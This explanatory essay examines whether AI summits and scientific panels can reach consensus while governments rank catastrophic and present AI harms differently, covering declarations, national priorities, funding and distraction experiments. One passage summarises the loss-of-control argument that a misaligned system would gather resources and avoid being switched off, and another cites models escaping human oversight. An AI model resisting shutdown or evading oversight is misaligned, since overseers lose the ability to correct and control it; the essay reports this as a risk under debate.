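# Can diplomatic consensus on AI risk survive disagreement about which risks matter most?

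## What are the summits and scientific panels, and what counts as consensus in them?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each held one since. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, as the Swiss broadcaster La Télé reported in *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

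At each summit, governments endorse a declaration. These declarations are not legally binding, so a government that ignores one risks little more than its reputation.

The governments at these meetings disagree about which dangers matter most. Some worry most about a catastrophe caused by very advanced systems, others about harm AI is already doing, and many poorer countries about being left without the technology. They still produce joint texts, and since 2023 they have also asked scientists to report what the evidence shows.

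"Consensus on AI risk" can therefore mean either a political consensus, which is a text stating what governments are willing to say together, or a scientific consensus, which is a report stating what experts think the evidence supports. It is considered acceptable for a government to sign a declaration to please the host or to avoid looking isolated, but an expert who signed a scientific report for those reasons would have failed at the job. Experts can also publish their disagreements, whereas diplomats usually have to find wording that accommodates theirs.

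### The four summits

| Summit | Place and date | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in October 2024) |
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU |
| AI Action Summit | Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
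| AI Impact Summit | New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and one UN agency |

Press and academic accounts often give country counts that differ from the official ones. For example, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, while *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) puts attendance at 27.

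The Seoul summit produced two texts on successive days, a leaders' declaration and then a ministers' statement. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers' statement had almost the same supporters as the Bletchley declaration, without Brazil, China and Ireland but with Mexico and New Zealand. The leaders' declaration had far fewer supporters, so counting it alone gives the false impression that support collapsed after Bletchley.

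The Élysée, the French president's office, published the official list of Paris signatories in its *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) on the summit's second day. It names 58 countries and two regional bodies, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same 60 names in English. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts 61 countries and blocs in *France's AI Action Summit*, and the trade publication HRD gives 64 in *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Some of the discrepancy probably comes from an early list attached to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which has 73 names, includes Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and lists the AI company Hugging Face among the countries.

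The number of endorsers of the New Delhi declaration grew after the summit. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, first announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later the ministry added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, bringing the total to 91, as IANS, an Indian news agency, reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it dates from between the two announcements. The two organisations on that list are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The final total is therefore 89 countries and two organisations, although some headlines came close to saying "91 countries".

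These totals are a poor measure of how far agreement spread. Six EU member states were on the Bletchley list, while all 27 were on the Paris list, along with the EU itself. Excluding EU members, the number of countries rose from 22 at Bletchley to 31 in Paris and 62 in New Delhi, so most of the growth outside the EU came at the last summit. Bletchley's list was also short because its guest list was short. CSIS notes that the UK had capped attendance, while France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries.

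Which countries are on each list matters more. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi texts but not the Paris one. China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts but neither of the Seoul texts. Ritchie and colleagues call Bletchley the first major international declaration on AI safety with both American and Chinese signatures. Of the later texts, only New Delhi's has both.

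### The two scientific bodies

A scientific assessment body is a group of experts with an official mandate to summarise the evidence for governments without prescribing policy. AI has two such bodies, with different origins.

The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the Bletchley summit, where the countries present agreed to support a report then called "State of the Science". Britain's technology ministry commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the writing group, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Academics write the report with advice from a panel that includes representatives of the participating countries. Its main readers are governments, and at Seoul leaders said they intended to use such assessments to guide and align their policies. An interim edition was out by then,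 and the first full edition followed a week before the Paris summit.

The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*, 2025). The Secretary-General recommended 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments. They write an annual report for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all member states. *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* (UN News) reports that the panel has no power to set rules or recommend policies, and that its first report was due at the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026.

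### How governments reach consensus

In diplomacy, consensus means that participants adopt a text because none of them objects strongly enough to block it or stay out, even if it is nobody's first choice. Typically the host circulates a draft, delegations send comments, and the host revises the text until the objections stop or become tolerable. By diplomatic custom, a delegation that doesn't object to a sentence has accepted it. At the summits, this custom can only apply to the drafting, because participants have to endorse the final text explicitly for the host to know which names to print.

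Preparing a summit takes months. For Paris, France drew on a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit*. A working group on AI governance also contributed. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and met for seven months to find points of consensus and map who governs what.

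Two documents that EU officials sent to the member states show the last days before a summit. One of them, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), reached delegations on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, with "XX countries" where the number of participants would go. At least one sentence changed before adoption. In the draft, governments reported that they had worked towards a mapping of AI governance, which had been the working group's task, but in the adopted text they only take note of discussions in existing forums.

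The New Delhi draft changed less. A revised version, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), went to delegations on 10 February 2026, eight days before the summit's main sessions. It still listed the endorsers as placeholders A, B and C. The hosts later removed the number of countries, and the adopted text otherwise differs from this draft only in spelling, punctuation and grammar. Any bargaining over the substance had finished by the time this draft circulated, and governments that disliked the result could only choose whether to sign it.

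Countries can decline to sign a summit declaration, as the United States and the United Kingdom both did in Paris, for different reasons. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with the harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The other 58 countries went ahead without them. So no state has a formal veto at a summit, but some have something close to one. CSIS observes that the two refusals dominated the news from Paris. A host who wants to avoid such headlines has good reason to make concessions to the United States, and much less reason to make them to a small country whose refusal few would notice.

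Three other procedures produce international texts or decisions, and readers of news reports can easily confuse them with consensus.

Under majority voting, a decision stands even if some countries object. The UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel this way. The United States objected to the panel and asked for a recorded vote, which went 117 to 2, as Digital Watch reports in *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. If the Assembly had needed consensus, the US objection could have blocked the appointments. The vote got the panel started, but it also put on record that the country with many of the leading AI companies opposed it.

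Unanimity in a treaty body is stricter than summit consensus because one member's refusal stops the others from going ahead. NATO admits new members by unanimity, so Türkiye and Hungary could delay Sweden's accession until 2024. Under the same rule, the Paris summit would not have produced a declaration.

The host of a summit writes the chair's summary and publishes it under its own name, without needing other participants to agree to or sign it. The UK government's summary from Bletchley is bolder than the declaration issued alongside it. It records a suggestion that governments might presume models dangerous until proven safe, and the view of "multiple participants" that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Neither idea is in the declaration. The summary does not attribute these ideas to particular governments, so it is good evidence of what participants discussed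 but almost no evidence of what any state would accept.

### The dangers in dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The governments at Bletchley defined it similarly, as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and included some narrower systems that could do harm. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT in 2023, was frontier AI then but no longer is, because newer models are more capable.

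Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large and possibly irreversible harm. For example, a model could give a terrorist group real help in making a biological weapon. Ministers at Seoul included this among the severe risks they wanted to guard against, along with models that escape human oversight. Most discussion of catastrophic risk concerns frontier AI, because older or weaker systems lack the abilities that cause concern.

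Present harm, which many writers call near-term harm, is harm from AI that people have already documented. One example is a recruitment tool that rejects good applicants because its designers trained it on biased records. Such a tool can be far less advanced than frontier models, and discrimination law may already cover it.

The two classes overlap, partly because "catastrophic" refers to the size of a harm and "present" to whether it has happened yet, so a present harm can grow into a catastrophic one. A model that helps a petty criminal write malicious software is doing present harm. A stronger model that does the same kind of work for someone more ambitious might help to shut down a power grid. The classes also overlap on disinformation. The Bletchley text lists deceptive content among the general risks of AI, and its paragraph on frontier AI includes disinformation as a risk that frontier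 systems may amplify.

According to the UK government's summary, participants at Bletchley still held a range of views on which risks to put first, though they noted that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on existing ones. The two kinds of work are compatible, but ministry staff and space in declarations are limited, so governments that agree both kinds of risk are real can still disagree about which should get more.

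People often confuse two questions. The first is whether governments that rank the dangers so differently can agree at all, and if so, whether they can agree on risk rather than on something easier. The second is whether such an agreement changes how governments and companies behave.

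## Who puts which AI risks first, and why?

The widest evidence on who worries about what comes from a consultation the UN held before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026. Governments, organisations and individuals sent in 1,532 submissions by the deadline at the end of April, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the Dialogue. They chose their priorities from seven themes set by the General Assembly. Two were "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. The other five were AI's social, economic and cultural implications; the compatibility of different countries' rules; human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight; and open-source software, data and models.

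Governments were the only group of respondents to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. These results come from *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies.

The ranking is rough. Respondents could tick up to four themes and were not asked to rank their choices, according to the OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries that reproduced the question in its own submission. "First" therefore probably means "ticked most often", and a government that ticked both capacity-building and safety counted towards both. ITU gives no percentages, so governments may have preferred capacity-building by a wide margin or by only a few ticks.

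*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) points out that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than anyone else. Many of the groups that ticked safety probably work in the same countries as the governments that ticked capacity-building, so it would also be a mistake to read the result as a split between poor and rich countries.

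Some of those who ticked safety had little interest in catastrophe. CCG and GNI (2026), a research centre in Delhi and an international coalition on digital rights, asked the UN to move beyond "frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. They also mentioned the exploitation of workers who label training data. The Global Digital Justice Forum, in another civil society submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), began its argument for choosing safety with growing evidence of harms. The GSA (2026), an alliance of groups from the Global South, asked for agreed "red lines" and a way to suspend systems that pose unacceptable risks. People who fear catastrophe often ask for the same measures, but the alliance based its request on human rights, democracy and social well-being.

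### What African governments write and say

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied how African governments talk about AI in their own words. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, covering ten countries and the African Union. They also included the national AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union's continental strategy. The collection was too small and too mixed for software that sorts texts by topic, so they read every document in full and graded its tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety by hand. For the strategies, they also graded how specific the plans were.

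Every strategy received the top grade for emphasis on development. Nigeria connects AI with its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. The grades for safety vary much more:

| Attention to safety | National and AU strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | Kenya, South Africa, African Union |
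| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Ethiopia's strategy scores high on safety, but its leaders' speeches score low. Strategies often contain promises that governments lack the staff to keep, so the speeches may better reflect what a government cares about.

When these governments do discuss danger, they concentrate on disinformation, data privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call such risks "proximate", a category that corresponds closely to present harm. They contrast them with "structural" risks, which may grow as AI becomes more capable: power concentrated in a few states or companies, weaker democratic control, and systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. They found little sustained discussion of structural risks anywhere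 in the collection. The two categories overlap, though. Kenya's strategy names the power of technology platforms as a problem, which Iluobe and Selvan class as a proximate risk even though it concerns concentrated power.

Part of the explanation is practical. Disinformation and bias have victims who can complain, and existing laws and regulators can address both problems. Deepfakes also hurt politicians personally. By contrast, an African parliament can do little on its own about a model being developed in California.

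The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that African governments neglect safety more than others do, and it describes Africa as not unusual in putting adoption ahead of governance. The grades also depend on two people's judgement, and language barriers kept some documents out. But the main pattern is so uniform that a few different grades would hardly change it.

### What the larger powers put first

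The United States puts adoption and economic growth first. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American speaker at the Geneva dialogue also emphasised adoption and growth. The administration thinks government should examine the few models that might threaten national security and leave the rest of the industry alone. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, but it expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

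China frames its AI policy as a balance between development and safety. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) traces this framing through a series of Chinese policy documents, which also address loss of control over AI. Experts wrote the report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, so it is a guide to official thinking but not an official statement. It puts the UN at the centre of global governance. It also treats export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips, as an obstacle to cooperation on safety, which implies that withholding chips makes the world less safe.

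The European Union regulates both kinds of danger. Its AI Act covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. In Geneva, its representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk uses by 16 months, while the transparency rules took effect in August 2026. The delay mainly affects protection against present harms.

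Britain has shifted its focus towards security. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of its concerns. The list includes both possible catastrophes and crimes that already happen every day, but not bias. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global principles and standards.

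India puts national capability first. At the same meeting, its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own goals. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects that speech and those of ten other governments. Several of these governments see being left without the technology as the main danger. Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo said, in almost the same words, that the digital divide must not become an AI divide.

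Priorities among AI risks have different causes, and the cause affects how a disagreement can be resolved. New evidence may settle a disagreement about facts, but it will not persuade a government that already accepts the evidence and objects to the cost of acting on it.

### Facts: how likely is a catastrophe?

The best-known split among scientists is between the three men who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, think that catastrophe is a serious possibility. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 article in *Science* that they wrote with others, warns of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control. The argument about control is that companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals on their own, but nobody knows how to make sure that such systems adopt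 the goals their designers intended. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. Hinton said in late 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the fear that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023. He argues that language models lack a working understanding of the physical world and cannot really plan, so they will not lead to anything that could overpower people. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He says engineers will design the goals of future systems, build in limits, and improve safety gradually, as they did with jet engines.

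The UN scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, reported in July 2026 that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size roughly every four to seven months. This growth makes it harder to dismiss the danger, as LeCun does, on the ground that current systems are too limited. It does not refute his other argument, that engineers will learn to control stronger systems, although the panel also found that reliable methods of control were lagging behind.

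Joanna Bryson, a scholar of AI ethics, rejects the question as it is usually put. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Bryson (2026) argues that AI is an artefact that people design and in most cases sell, so the law should hold its makers to the duties that apply to other products. She asked for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". On this view, calling AI the source of danger is misleading because it distracts from the people who built and released it. Someone who worries about catastrophe could accept everything she says about liability and add that a company cannot pay compensation for a disaster on that scale.

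Surveys suggest that most researchers belong to neither camp. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Among the scenarios they were asked to rate, false information such as deepfakes ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. So a researcher can consider extinction a real possibility and still worry more about deepfakes. The survey dates from late 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

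The facts about present harm are less disputed but far from complete. Zeng and colleagues cite an OECD database in which recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The database draws on news reports, so some of the rise reflects increased coverage of AI. It also gives minor errors the same weight as incidents that ruin someone's life.

A less prominent factual dispute concerns capacity-building itself. Aneja and Gupta, who work at an Indian research organisation, criticise the UN for assuming that more access to AI is always desirable. They ask who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads, and whether it works in development projects at all. If it often fails, the governments that put capacity-building first have less to gain than they think.

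### Values: how should governments weigh a small chance of vast harm?

People who agree on all the probabilities can still rank the risks differently. Suppose that a government can afford only one of two programmes. One will certainly save 10,000 lives. The other will lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill 100 million people from 1% to 0.9%. Multiplying the deaths by the change in probability gives the expected number of lives saved:

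100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000

The second programme is ten times better by this measure, even though it will very probably save nobody. People who put catastrophic risk first often reason this way. Many add that the harm of extinction goes beyond the number of deaths, because nobody would be left to recover or learn from the mistake.

One reply is that nobody can measure how much the second programme lowers the risk. If the reduction is only a hundredth as large as assumed, the programme saves an expected 1,000 lives and the first programme is the better choice. Officials can't tell which case they are in, but they can check whether a fraud victim got her money back. Another reply, which would hold even if officials knew the exact figures, is that a government has duties to the people it governs now. Some philosophers also think that a person facing certain harm has a stronger claim than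 a great many people who each face a tiny risk.

The choice between risks is starker in poor countries. Iluobe and Selvan discuss the idea that AI safety is a luxury good, which governments buy only after they have paid for clinics and schools. They quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who has said that Africa should not even talk about AI while people lack electricity. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, draws the opposite conclusion from the same poverty, that standing still is the greater risk: "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

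Iluobe and Selvan think the luxury argument mostly fails, because disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already reached Africa and dependence on foreign technology is growing. This is a good answer for present harms, but it works less well for a catastrophe that may never come, where the luxury argument was strongest.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, is concerned first with liberty. He told the General Assembly that government control over innovation means giving some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. Someone who holds this view might accept a high estimate of AI's danger and still oppose most of the proposed remedies.

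### Interests: who bears the harm, and who pays for precaution?

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%, according to the UN panel's figures. A rule that slowed the development of frontier AI would therefore first affect companies in those two countries. But it would also delay the benefits for everyone else, and a country with too few doctors may lose more from a delay than one with plenty. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He conceded that AI could serve war, but pointed to what it could do for health, education and farming.

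Some governments also want AI companies to invest. In Argentina, Milei promised not to regulate pre-emptively, and offered tax incentives and limited liability for companies operating with AI agents. Limited liability can shift part of the cost of an accident from the company to the people harmed. Argentina may gain investment, but a badly controlled agent could create risks well beyond the country's borders.

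Other countries supply the raw materials. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines cobalt, and its prime minister linked AI infrastructure to the minerals it requires. South Africa's foreign minister wants more of the processing to happen in Africa. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* on the Geneva dialogue, civil society groups say that AI's environmental damage often falls on workers and communities far from those who benefit most. These people are already being harmed, so a debate about hypothetical harm can look like a way of ignoring them.

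Several researchers suspect that AI companies benefit from talk of catastrophe. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made a similar argument in 2023, in reply to an open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models. They wrote that the letter focused on imagined future minds and overlooked exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. These critics claim that warnings about superhuman AI advertise the product by implying that it is very powerful, shift blame from a company's decisions to the machine's behaviour, and encourage licensing rules that only large companies can afford.

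The claim about licensing is plausible, because established firms in many industries have gained from rules that keep out competitors. But it is a poor test of whether the danger is real. Bengio is an academic with no frontier model to sell, and companies can profit from enthusiasm about AI as well as from fear of it. LeCun, who also accused rival companies of using fear to win favourable rules, was then working for Meta, which gave away its models and stood to lose from licensing. Drawing on research into the political influence of large technology firms, Iluobe and Selvan reverse the accusation, suggesting that outside pressure pushes African governments towards adopting AI and away from safety.

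### Trust: who would control the rules?

A government can share concerns about frontier AI and still object to how others might address them. In September 2026 Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and for work on a possible international institution. The Norwegian government said 22 leaders supported the appeal at its launch. Two days later Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He objected to the prospect of a few countries or companies deciding who may have the technology.

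Such governments have reason from experience to be suspicious. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, examined a sample of international efforts to govern AI and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 took part in none. Most of the 118 are in the Global South. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, concluded that because AI affects every state, every state should have the chance to shape its rules. Türkiye's president wants a UN convention. Britain's plan to agree global principles through the G20 would exclude most countries from the negotiations, whatever the principles were.

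China and the United States, the two largest AI powers, are each gathering partners. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The American-led Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had reached 24 signatories the month before. Zeng and colleagues regard export controls as a bid for strategic advantage. A Chinese official who agrees with them may see an American proposal to limit frontier AI on safety grounds as one more export control. American officials, in turn, worry that an organisation based in Shanghai would serve China's strategic interests.

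Companies want influence over the rules as well. The CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology firms, asked the UN to let industry take part on equal terms with governments, arguing that companies know how AI works in practice. Aneja and Gupta reply that putting ministers, executives and campaigners in one room does not make them equally powerful.

Countries that trust the motives of those who write AI safety tests may still doubt their competence. Iluobe and Selvan cite research finding that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions, because languages, infrastructure and state capacity differ. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. A model that passes in London or San Francisco may fail in Kano, and the people who discover the failure will have had no part in designing the test.

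## Must catastrophic and present harms be traded off against each other?

Different rankings of AI's dangers lead to conflict only if work on one danger takes something away from work on another. Many critics say that it does. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes that passage and answers it. Three years later, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the same complaint, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

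The distraction argument, as Roytburg and Miller (2025) call it in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, holds that focusing on unlikely but enormous dangers takes talent, funding and attention away from harms that people, many of them in marginalised communities, already suffer. On this view, those people have to wait for justice until somebody has dealt with a danger that may never arrive.

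The reverse claim, by the same reasoning, is that an official who spends the year on complaints about biased software and deepfakes has no time left for a danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

Either kind of crowding out could happen in four ways. A summit has only so many sessions, so one topic can push another off the agenda. Government and foundation funding is also limited. Voters may only be able to worry about so much, and politicians follow them. Finally, a regulator has to choose which companies and products to watch, and a rule written for one danger may miss the other.

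*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and questions each causal step. Some critics say, for example, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made people more worried. Even if the talk did cause the hype, critics would need to show that the hype drew effort away from addressing current harms. But the paper concedes that some distraction is possible when people talk only about future systems and play down the harm existing ones do.

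### Does fear of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

The best evidence concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

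They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions on a single topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

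The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. A distraction effect would appear as negative numbers in the rows on immediate harm.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
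| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.*

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look positive by chance. Three effects remain significant after the correction, and all three are increases. In the first study, headlines about extinction even made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause immediate harm.

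The one negative result deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. In Study 2, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points, a result that narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). It did not reappear in Study 3, but that study was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random.

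Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. If either danger gets too little public concern, it is the catastrophic one. A later message test with 1,063 people suggests the same. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

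Research on climate change offers a comparison, because COVID-19 suddenly gave people something new to fear. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked attitudes in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 UK residents before the pandemic and again in June 2020, and found little sign that their concern about the climate had fallen. But *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found that posts about the climate expressed less fear and anxiety during surges of COVID, most clearly in 2020.

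So people seem able to worry about more risks than they can attend to. This limits what we can learn about diplomacy from the survey experiments, because diplomacy depends on attention. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a delegation with one afternoon left has to choose which paragraph to fight over. Diplomats also follow instructions from their capitals, and are unlikely to change position after reading five headlines. And all the participants lived in the United States or Britain, which leaves out the countries whose governments most want access to the technology. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

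The LessWrong forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the evidence by treating the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes herself was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most from a list of 24. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. No risk came near a majority, and the leading ones included both possible catastrophes and harms that have already begun.

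### Summits, money and regulators

Crowding out is easiest to see in agenda time. Bletchley held four roundtables on risk. Three dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control in frontier AI, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers argued that existing international processes and national laws were better suited to dealing with such harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those processes and laws actually address them. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order (since revoked) that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as frontier models. In that case, at least, the summit's emphasis did not keep present harms out of national policy.

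The two concerns mostly have different donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated in November 2026, puts AI safety funding from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, at $409 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026, not all of them from AI. On the present-harms side, ten American foundations have formed Humanity AI, which promises $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the AI Now Institute and DAIR, the research institute founded by Timnit Gebru, among the first recipients, with $500,000 each.

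Humanity AI's pledge amounts to $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient alone plans for 2026. Humanity AI isn't the only funder of work on present harms, so the real gap is probably smaller. But a gap does not show that one side took the other's money. Coefficient funds about a dozen causes, and if it stopped funding AI safety, the money would more likely go to another of them than to DAIR. Groups working on present harms also kept their funders after the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news in the spring of 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant.

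The funding imbalance may matter more for people than for projects. A young researcher will find more jobs on the better-funded side, and a ministry looking for an adviser will find more candidates there. Among published researchers, though, neither side has crowded out the other so far. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,874 purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics.

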